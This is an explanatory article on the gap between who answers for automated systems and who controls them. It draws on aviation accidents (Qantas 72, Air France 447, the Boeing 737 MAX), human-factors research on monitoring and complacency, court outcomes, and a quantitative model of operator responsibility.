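# The gap between accountability and control in automation, and how machine learning widens it

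## What accountability and control mean in automation

The accountability-control gap is a mismatch between the people who answer for what an automated system does and the people who can affect it. When someone works by hand, they are usually the same person. A carpenter who cuts a board too short had control over the cut and has to explain the waste. When a machine does the cutting, its operator may still have to explain the waste, even though the machine's behaviour depends on decisions other people made elsewhere, perhaps years earlier.

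Qantas flight 72 is a clear case. On 7 October 2008 the aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of the three units that measure its speed, attitude and angle to the airflow began sending false readings. The autopilot disconnected. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, first switched to the second autopilot, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025), but the faulty unit kept sending bad data to the flight computers. Caution messages piled up, but investigators from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (the ATSB) later found that none of them pointed to a problem with the flight controls. Two minutes after the first false reading, the computers pitched the nose down. Sullivan immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the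 12 crew were injured.

As captain, Sullivan was accountable for the safety of everyone on board. ATSB investigators interviewed the crew, compared their account with the flight recorder, and concluded in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the crew's response had been timely and appropriate. But Sullivan could not have foreseen the dive or stopped it as it began. The faulty unit and a flaw in software that Airbus had developed in 1991 and 1992 together caused the dive, and Airbus's own reviews, simulations and tests had missed the flaw.

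### Automation and the people who supervise it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes design rules for the systems its own staff use. *Automation*, a chapter in the 2003 edition, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a person used to perform. This definition covers thermostats as well as autopilots. Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) is a later edition of the rules.

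Most important automation leaves a person in charge, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) sets out the standard account, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The computer continuously senses and acts, while the person occasionally gives it commands and receives reports. Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five steps: planning the task, programming the computer to do it, monitoring the result, intervening when the task is done or something goes wrong, and learning for next time. During cruise, for example, an airline pilot is mostly monitoring.

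Supervisors with the same job title, however, can have very different amounts of control. Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6 it picks an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it, and at level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards. At level 10 its program determines both whether it does the job and whether it tells the person. A supervisor at level 5 and one at level 7 might sign the same form accepting responsibility for the results. The scale does not record that responsibility, and Kaber, one of the critics whom Tsamados and colleagues cite, objects that it ignores moral responsibility.

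The flaw on flight 72 was in a rule that engineers had written by hand. The flight computers compared three readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If either of the first two strayed far from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The rule worked well except when false spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart, and once investigators had discovered this, Airbus could rewrite it. A learned component has no such rule to find. Developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The component's response to an input unlike the examples depends on all those numbers together, and people can seldom predict it by reading them. Some learned components stay fixed after training, but others keep changing with the data they receive in service. For this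 reason, the organisational researchers Grote, Parker and Crowston, in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as the first technology that its own use fundamentally reshapes.

### Accountability

People use the word "accountability" loosely in politics. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper about the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared it to a dustbin full of good intentions. He proposed a narrow meaning, which much later writing on AI has adopted. Under his definition, an actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which is a person or body that can question the actor and pass judgement on the answers. The actor may then face consequences.

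Much of what passes for accountability fails this test. A company that publishes data about its software is more transparent, but it has not answered to anyone unless a particular forum examines the data and can demand more. Consulting the public before a decision does not count either, because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, even if people behave differently beforehand because they expect to be asked about it. For Bovens, consequences need only be possible. He avoided the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish and still gets results, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Auditors, for example, expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. Similarly, the ATSB does not punish pilots or manufacturers, but airlines and aviation regulators can act on its findings.

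An actor may face several forums at once, each with its own standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A surgeon, for instance, may have to satisfy an employer, a professional tribunal and a court separately. Forums face the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. A forum can then hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to his or her part. Bovens thinks the last option is by far the fairest, but it also needs the most information. Automation makes that information harder to get because the contributors now include people who finished their work long before anything went wrong, about sixteen years before in the case of flight 72.

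What a person has to answer for can differ too. Boos and Grote (2012), in *Designing Controllable Accountabilities of Future Internet of Things Applications*, distinguished three kinds of accountability:

- Visibility is giving others an account of one's actions that they can understand and use in their own work.
- Role responsibility, which Boos and Grote call simply "responsibility", is carrying out the duties of one's position, whether these come from formal rules, professional norms or the way the work is organised.
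- Liability is answering to law, regulation or contract.

Visibility fits Bovens's definition least well, because a colleague who reads a shift log may have no power to judge the person who wrote it. It seems best to treat visibility as accountability only where somebody can demand the log and hold a bad record against its author.

Boos and Grote applied the distinction to a prototype for detecting counterfeit medicines, on trial in two pharmacies, and interviewed ten future users as well as developers and industry partners. A pharmacy assistant scans a barcode or radio tag on a package, and the system reports whether the product is genuine. The assistant's role responsibility is to scan the package and deal properly with the result. But the system's result depends partly on the package's route through the supply chain, which the manufacturer, wholesaler and carriers must each have recorded.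 Visibility therefore falls largely on them. Liability would fall on the pharmacy as a business, under a future regulation that Boos and Grote imagined. If a customer receives a fake, the assistant is the only one of these parties the customer has met, and quite possibly the one least able to have prevented it.

### Control

Control here means being able to bring about the outcomes one intends. *Controllable accountabilities* (Boos, Guenter and colleagues, 2013) lists three conditions of control alongside the three kinds of accountability. *Transparency* means that a person can tell what the system is doing. *Predictability* means that they can tell what it will do next and what their own actions will lead to. *Influence* means that they have the tools, time and authority to change the result.

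An operator needs transparency, predictability and influence to have control, and losing any one of them leaves her without it, however good the other two are. An operator at a chemical plant might have thorough training, clear displays and a working relief valve that she is permitted to use. If the pressure display freezes at a normal value, she loses transparency. She knows what the valve does and can reach it, but she has no reason to open it. If the display works but the control software sometimes compensates for the open valve by pumping in more feed, and she cannot tell when it will, she loses predictability. She can see the pressure rising and open the valve, but she does not know whether that will help. If the software is predictable but rejects her command, she loses influence. She can see the pressure climbing and knows that the vessel will fail in ten minutes, but she cannot open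 the valve.

In real cases, the loss of control is less clear-cut. Sullivan had some transparency, because he noticed that his own display was unreliable and flew by the other instruments, but he had no warning of what was about to happen. The system's behaviour was not predictable to anyone, including Airbus. Sullivan lost influence for about two seconds, then regained it and returned the aircraft to its altitude. Who had control of flight 72 therefore depends on the moment in question. The pharmacy assistants had a more ordinary problem. They used the scanner themselves but did not know whether the system would report a suspect product after an alert or they had to, or whether the product should go back to the wholesaler, to the manufacturer or to a government agency. The designers could have fixed this by telling them.

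The FAA's design rules cover the same conditions. Automation should keep users informed of its mode, intent, function and output, it must behave predictably, and it should allow manual override. One reason the agency gives for keeping the user in command is that the user is "ultimately" responsible for the task. The agency assumes that the user is accountable and asks designers to provide control to match, whereas Grote and colleagues would make accountability depend on control. The FAA does allow automation to overrule the user when there is too little time for the user to decide. The user has almost no influence at those moments, yet the rule about command makes no exception for them.

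Control is also relative. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that one must always specify who is in control and at what level. An airline controls which aircraft it flies, and a pilot controls the path of one. Long before the flight, engineers controlled how the aircraft's computers would treat a false reading. The definition usefully includes goal-setting, because a clerk who approves a computer's recommendations may understand them and have the power to reject them, yet have no say in what the system is for.

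Managers usually use "control" to mean constraining what other people do so that it serves the organisation, a meaning that Grote and colleagues set aside. Accountability is a tool of this managerial control, which is why Bovens can call it a form of control. A supervisor may use targets and disciplinary powers to constrain an operator closely even when neither of them can control the machine.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for what people do before or during operation, at the level of engineering and daily work, and "oversight" for what happens at the level of policy and governance, or after the event. Fuel injection in a car runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance. Oversight includes hearing appeals against automated decisions, imposing liability for harm and collecting reports of near misses.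 Oversight that aims to prevent harm also needs control to work. Testers who attack a system to find its faults, for example, prevent nothing unless somebody can then change it. The boundary is partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood point out that a factory can treat the inspector at the end of an automated line as part of the line, which makes inspection a control, or as a separate check on it, which makes inspection oversight. The distinction is clear on flight 72, where Sullivan's pull on the sidestick was an attempt at control, and the inquiry was oversight that came too late to affect those two seconds.

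### The gap, in both directions

A gap between accountability and control is specific to a person, an outcome and a period of time. In one form, a person has to answer for the outcome but lacks enough transparency, predictability or influence to bring about what they intend. In the other, a person has control but no forum can demand an explanation from them. Grote and colleagues call both forms misalignment. They expect both to raise the risk of harm, because people in the first position have every reason to prevent an accident but lack the means, while those in the second may consider only their own interests.

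The two forms can also arise together, when the party in control passes accountability to a party without control. For example, a company might sell hospitals a diagnostic program, keep its workings secret, and require by contract that the doctor verify every result. The doctor then answers for errors she cannot detect, and the company, which could reduce them, has less reason to do so. This did not happen with flight 72, because the ATSB examined Airbus's software as closely as the crew's conduct and Airbus rewrote the algorithm. In the pharmacies, pharmacists saw such a transfer coming and resisted it. They did not want to check medicines in front of customers, partly because they would then have to answer for a wholesaler's mistake. They preferred to check deliveries in the back office, where they felt more in control.

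People normally have only partial control over outcomes, and not every shortfall in control is a gap worth worrying about. Drivers answer for their driving even though they don't control the ice on the road. People disagree about how much control someone must have before it is fair to demand an answer from them.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have focused on the operator. Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" of 1983 is the classic statement of the problem, and Zerilli et al. observed in 2019 that machine learning raises the field's old questions in a new form, as operators increasingly supervise. Researchers in sociotechnical design, who plan the technology and the organisation around it together, look beyond the operator. The work that Boos and Grote review includes making a system's actions intelligible to its users, deciding who gets audited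 and for what, and bringing designers and users into the same project. Philosophers have mostly asked about fairness. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on AI decision support, follows Gary Watson in holding that blame usually presupposes that a person knew what she was doing and had control over it. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts have detailed standards, but those standards have to specify who is accountable. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (2026) starts from Bovens's definition and identifies three parties, the manufacturer, the organisation that deploys the device and the regulator, each of which owes a different response to the same warning sign.

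## How the gap arises in conventional automation

The gap between accountability and control usually opens in stages, and engineers seldom intend it. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, mainly monitoring and handling emergencies. With little to do, the operator gets out of practice and loses track of what the system is doing, but stays formally in charge. After an accident, investigators find that the operator did something wrong, and often they are right. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described most of these stages when the typical operator worked in the control room of a chemical plant or a power station. Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that the problems she raised were still unresolved.

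### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, starts from a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. Some tasks are too hard to automate, so they stay with the operator, whether or not people do them well. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. The operator also has to deal with the designer's own mistakes.

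One of the remaining tasks is taking over when the automation fails. Bainbridge cites studies of operators changing a plant from one output level to another. An experienced operator made few adjustments and brought the output smoothly to its new level, while a novice made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when it fails. He may not be able to tell whether the fault or his own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to see how it was behaving, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had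 learned by doing the work manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The other task is monitoring. Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective visual attention on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Her evidence was the work of Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 25 and 28 per cent in each half-hour after that. Their attention declined early but did not collapse, so "impossible" is too strong, but a monitor who misses one signal in four is still a weak last defence against a rare and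 dangerous fault.

Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot verify them in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

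An override button therefore gives an operator less influence than it seems to. Even if the button works, the operator may no longer be able to run the process by hand, or may not know enough about its state to recognize when to take over. Bainbridge called monitoring one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire the abilities it demands. At one plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual control whenever the managers were away.

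Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system could shut itself down. Where a failure would develop within seconds, the protection must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training, which is awkward for any company that automates to save on labour. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her argument to training, procedures and design, which they think can also worsen the problems these measures are supposed to reduce.

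### Three ways of losing track

Later researchers divided the operator's difficulty into parts and tested them. One part, the *out-of-the-loop problem*, is that people who have been monitoring a system respond more slowly or perform worse when they take over than people who were in control all along. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 with a simulated car-navigation task. Volunteers chose routes with one of five levels of computer help, from none to full automation, and then the computer failed. Those who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and were slower to decide for themselves. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels, where volunteers still took part in the choice.

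*Complacency* is checking a system too little because it has been working well. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993. Their volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions, while an automatic system monitored a set of gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the volunteers had to catch any that the automation missed. For some volunteers, the automation always caught 14 of the 16. For others, it always caught 9, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Volunteers whose automation had a constant success rate caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation alternated caught about four-fifths.

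In a second experiment by the same researchers, volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. This suggests that "complacency" comes from having other tasks to do rather than from a fault of character. People with three tasks seem to give the least attention to the automated one, which is a fairly sensible way to divide their time. The laboratory automation also failed several times every ten minutes. Real systems may run for years without failing, so their operators may well pay even less attention than the volunteers with three tasks did.

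An *automation surprise* happens when a system does something its operator did not expect, often because it has switched modes by itself. In the 1980s Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, found pilots asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. When a pilot has to ask all three questions, the automation has already become much less transparent and predictable to her.

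### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330, the same type of aircraft as Qantas flight 72, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. The less experienced of the two co-pilots was flying and the other was monitoring. According to the final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, neither co-pilot had any high-altitude practice in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings.

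At 2:10:05 universal time, the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The crew could hear the disconnection warning and see a series of messages, but these listed only the consequences and did not identify the speed readings as the problem, although the flight computers had detected that the readings conflicted. The screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could lead a pilot to fear flying too fast. The computers had also switched to a backup mode, "alternate law", in which they no longer prevented a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot must then lower the nose.

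Throughout the flight the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded, so the crew had influence in a mechanical sense. The junior co-pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply. Within about eleven seconds, both men noticed that something was wrong with the speed readings. The senior co-pilot told his colleague several times to descend. The junior co-pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the speed shown on the left-hand display was correct again.

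The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 2:10:51. Neither pilot mentioned it. A different alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and the stall warning had gone off briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, when the crew may have taken it for a false alarm. The crew also faced an automation surprise. The flight director, a pair of display bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, had disappeared and come back by itself in a new mode, set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The bars now indicated nose up, while the correct response to the stall warning was nose down. The junior co-pilot kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

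The captain returned at about 2:11:42, and within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. The computers were designed to reject readings of the wing's angle when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning depended on those readings. Soon afterwards the junior co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, which made the readings valid and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions he apparently responded by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it. The crew could no longer predict how the warning would behave, because it sounded in response to the right action and stopped in response to the wrong one. By 2:12 only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered the aircraft. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

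BEA investigators found that the crew had made errors, including abrupt nose-up inputs and failing to recognise the stall. They attributed these errors to the pilots' training, the cockpit displays, surprise, and the poor use airlines, the manufacturer and regulators had made of earlier incidents. Other crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise had not used the emergency procedure either, and nearly all those who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. The BEA could offer only several possible explanations for why the junior co-pilot kept pulling back.

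People on the ground had more control over the probes than the crew did. Airbus and Air France knew that ice could block the probes and had decided to replace them. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. The European regulator had reviewed the earlier incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory. All three relied on an emergency procedure to contain the risk and did not find out that crews were not using it.

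After 17 years, French courts have still not settled who was criminally responsible for the deaths. Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, appeal judges revived it in 2021, and a trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Both said they would appeal, according to the Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). No individual stood trial, though Nelson Faria Marinho, the father in the headline, wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time.

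The appeal judges' summary, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), lists faults that correspond closely to the control the crew lacked. Airbus had not provided a message explaining the failure in its first seconds, had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident, and had been slow to inform airlines. It had also classed the failure as "major", when the next grade up, "hazardous", would have made it possible to ground the aircraft. Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and taken too little account of their reports of icing in 2008 and 2009. The judges found that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths.

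The trial court had also found mistakes by the companies, but no proof that they caused the crash. The two courts therefore differed mainly over whether the pilots' actions broke the chain of causes, and the appeal court held that they were part of it. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them", and the court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes further than the BEA's findings support, though an investigator can describe a pilot's inputs as excessive and still think the companies were chiefly at fault.

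### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crew of flight 447 lacked information that the companies had failed to pass on. Boeing went further with the 737 MAX and left a control system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had added this software to compensate for the aircraft's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s and changed its handling in some conditions. When the wing's angle to the air became too steep, based on a single sensor, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. On 29 October 2018, a false reading led MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Much the same happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

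The fullest account of what Boeing knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing had considered an indicator light for MCAS and rejected it. It wanted pilots of older 737s to need no simulator training for the new one, which was a selling point with airlines, and a system that called for such training would have put that goal at risk. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, while the safety case assumed a response within about four seconds. In 2017 Boeing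 also discovered that the warning for disagreement between the two angle sensors did not work on most of the fleet, and it continued to deliver aircraft.

The Lion Air pilots could see that their speed and altitude readings disagreed, and the control column was shaking to warn of a stall, but there was no mention of MCAS in the cockpit or in their manuals. Predicting what it would do was even harder, because MCAS stopped when a pilot used the electric switch on the control column to raise the nose, then started again five seconds after the pilot released it. A pilot who had just corrected the problem could reasonably think it was over. The crew could have stopped MCAS with two switches on the centre console that cut power to the motor that moved the tail. An existing checklist for a runaway tail called for these switches, but the pilots did not know they had this influence over the system.

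After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines about those switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the tail by hand, partly because they had left the engines at take-off thrust. They then appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Several concern Boeing: its assumptions about how pilots would respond, the reliance on one sensor, the missing guidance and the disabled warning. Others concern a repair shop that had set the sensor wrongly, and the crew's handling of checklists and communication, which had already shown weaknesses in training. According to Molloy's summary of the findings in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Boeing was the catalyst, but the disaster would not have happened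 without the other factors.

One individual, Mark Forkner, faced a criminal trial in the United States. He had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 and had dealt with the FAA about pilot training. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the agency, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. He ranked well below the executives who ran the programme, and his lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat.

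Boeing's own case ended without a trial, as *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (WTOP News, 2026) recounts. The Justice Department charged the company in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government and agreed not to prosecute if it paid and reformed. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken that agreement. It agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. Prosecutors offered new terms in 2025 that required no guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. Boeing agreed to a $243.6 million fine, another $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance work. O'Connor believed he had no power to refuse the deal, though in his opinion it "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Reuters, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The appeals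 court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. In May it refused to hear the families again (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

Boeing has accepted liability in the civil courts. In August 2026 a US jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish engineer who worked for the United Nations and died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026). Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) describes the engineer's widow hearing Boeing admit full responsibility in open court for the first time. Paying compensation is only part of being accountable in Bovens's sense. Boeing has paid a great deal, but it has never had to defend its decisions about MCAS before a criminal court that could convict it. Airbus and Air France had to do so over flight 447, for a fine of €225,000 each.

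O'Connor did reach one finding much like the Paris judges' view of causation when he ruled in 2022 that the passengers were victims of Boeing's alleged crime. According to the families' lawyer in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), O'Connor reasoned that if Boeing had been honest with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented the crashes.

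### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the last stage of the process after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. She argued that a human operator in a complex automated system can end up absorbing the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the operator is the closest person to the accident and the easiest to imagine acting differently.

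Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the valve the command to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. This and other readings misled them, and they cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission on the accident called the operators' actions the main reason an incident became a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. Elish thinks public accounts of the accident kept the criticism of the operators and left out most of the rest. Her other cases are flight 447, where news reports dwelt on the pilots' mistakes, and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018.

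Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere. The outcome of the Flight 447 case has also changed since she wrote, at least for now. But the companies did use the defence she describes. Airbus and Air France blamed pilot error throughout the French proceedings, and in April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told reporters that pilots had not completely followed the procedures. Putting the operators' mistakes in context required investigators with access to company records and, in France, a second trial, and accidents that kill fewer people seldom get that much attention.

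### Whom people blame when both err

If people who hear about an accident tend to blame the human, a crumple zone could form without any effort by a company. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested this in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). They described imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver steered and the other could override, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, the first by steering towards the pedestrian and the second by failing to intervene, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

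In a 2022 study by Niek Beckers and colleagues, participants judged crashes of partly automated cars whose drivers had to take over immediately. The participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. If that holds generally, explaining the out-of-the-loop problem to the public will not by itself shift much blame away from drivers.

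A third set of experiments, reported in Peng Liu and Yong Du's *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), had the opposite result. About a thousand people judged equivalent crashes caused by either the human or the automation in a shared-control car, and they judged the automation and its makers more harshly. The studies can be reconciled, since each of Liu and Du's crashes had a single culprit, while the case that worried Awad and colleagues had two. People may judge a machine harshly when it alone fails, but less harshly when a person should have stepped in, and under supervisory control there is always such a person. However, all three studies used short descriptions of imaginary car crashes, whereas judges and jurors in real cases hear weeks of expert evidence. The Paris appeal court, for example, cleared the pilots after eight weeks of it.

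### When the operator deserves credit or blame

The examples so far mostly show operators failing, partly because the evidence comes from accident reports. When a pilot deals with a fault and lands safely, there is often no inquiry. A working group of US regulators and airlines reported in 2013 that pilots had handled a malfunction on about a fifth of the ordinary flights that observers watched. Kevin Sullivan recovered flight 72 after two dives. Bainbridge argued that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

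The best example is the same Lion Air aircraft's flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on the evening before the crash. A different crew was flying with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down on them too. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit and could watch while the other two worked. The captain cut the power to the tail motor, and the crew flew the rest of the way by hand. They had no more information about MCAS than the crew who died the next morning. Their flight shows that recovery was possible, but not that Boeing could count on it, because few flights carry a third pilot.

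Operators sometimes deserve the blame. In October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots flew more than 100 miles past their destination, Minneapolis, while using their laptops, and were out of radio contact for over an hour. The autopilot was working, their displays showed where they were, and they could have turned the aircraft at any time. Long hours of monitoring may explain why they were bored, but they chose to open the laptops, against their airline's rules. The FAA revoked their licences, which seems fair.

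Operators can reasonably be judged by what they could see, predict and do at the time, and by whether other competent people in the same position had acted the same way. By that test, the flight 447 crew's failure to react to the first stall warning is little evidence of a fault particular to them, because other crews had reacted similarly. The long pull on the sidestick is more open to criticism. The test also applies to the crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft on its second-last flight. They had little control over MCAS but complete control over what they wrote in the technical log afterwards. They recorded the disagreeing instruments but left out the shaking control column and the switches they had used to stop the dives. The engineers in Jakarta treated a lesser fault, and the next crew took off without being told that the switches had stopped the dives, which was the information that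 would have helped them most.

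## Measuring how much an operator contributes to the outcome

Investigators usually describe an operator's part in an accident in words. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a numerical measure that a designer could calculate, preferably before the system goes into service. It measures causal responsibility, which is how much the operator contributes to what the system does, regardless of role responsibility, the duties assigned to the operator. An operator with heavy duties and a tiny contribution may have to answer for outcomes that he did little to shape.

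### Entropy and the formula

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Entropy is how unsure one is of a result before learning it, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, because there is nothing to learn. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes in between, at about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result. The general formula multiplies the probability of each possible result by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

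H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y.

In the model, a system acquires information, analyses it, selects an action and carries the action out. The letters Y₁ to Yₘ stand for the automation's measurements, Yₐ for its analysis and Yₛ for the action it selects. Z is the action that finally happens. The operator's share is

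Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The denominator is the total uncertainty about what the system will do. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the automation measured, concluded and selected. Douer and Meyer assume that the system has no other source of noise, so they attribute this remaining uncertainty to the operator. If the automation is a simple alarm Y and the operator makes the final decision X, the operator's share is H(X | Y) / H(X).

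Suppose an alarm sounds in half of all cases, and in every case an operator decides whether to shut down a machine. If he always follows the alarm, anyone who knows whether it sounded also knows what he did, and his share is 0. If his decisions are independent of the alarm, his share is 1. Suppose instead that he departs from the alarm at random in one case out of ten. He still shuts the machine down half the time, so the total uncertainty about his decision is one bit. For someone who knows whether the alarm sounded, his decision is as uncertain as the toss of a bent coin that lands heads nine times out of ten. That uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so his share is about 0.47.

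### Contribution without control

That is a high score for someone who in effect departs from the alarm at random, one time in ten. A colleague who departs from it only when it is wrong would also score 0.47, if the alarm is wrong one time in ten, whether it sounds or stays silent, and she catches every error. But she raises the proportion of correct decisions from 90 to 100 per cent, while he lowers it to 82. Only she has control over the outcome. An operator who tossed a fair coin would score 1, and one who always did the opposite of what the alarm indicated would score 0, even though he reversed every decision.

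Douer and Meyer have a partial defence. Their own calculations assume a rational operator who knows how good the automation is and departs from it only when his own information justifies doing so, never at random. But they also say that the general formula doesn't require the operator to be rational, and anyone who applies it to records of real decisions will count slips and bad guesses as contribution.

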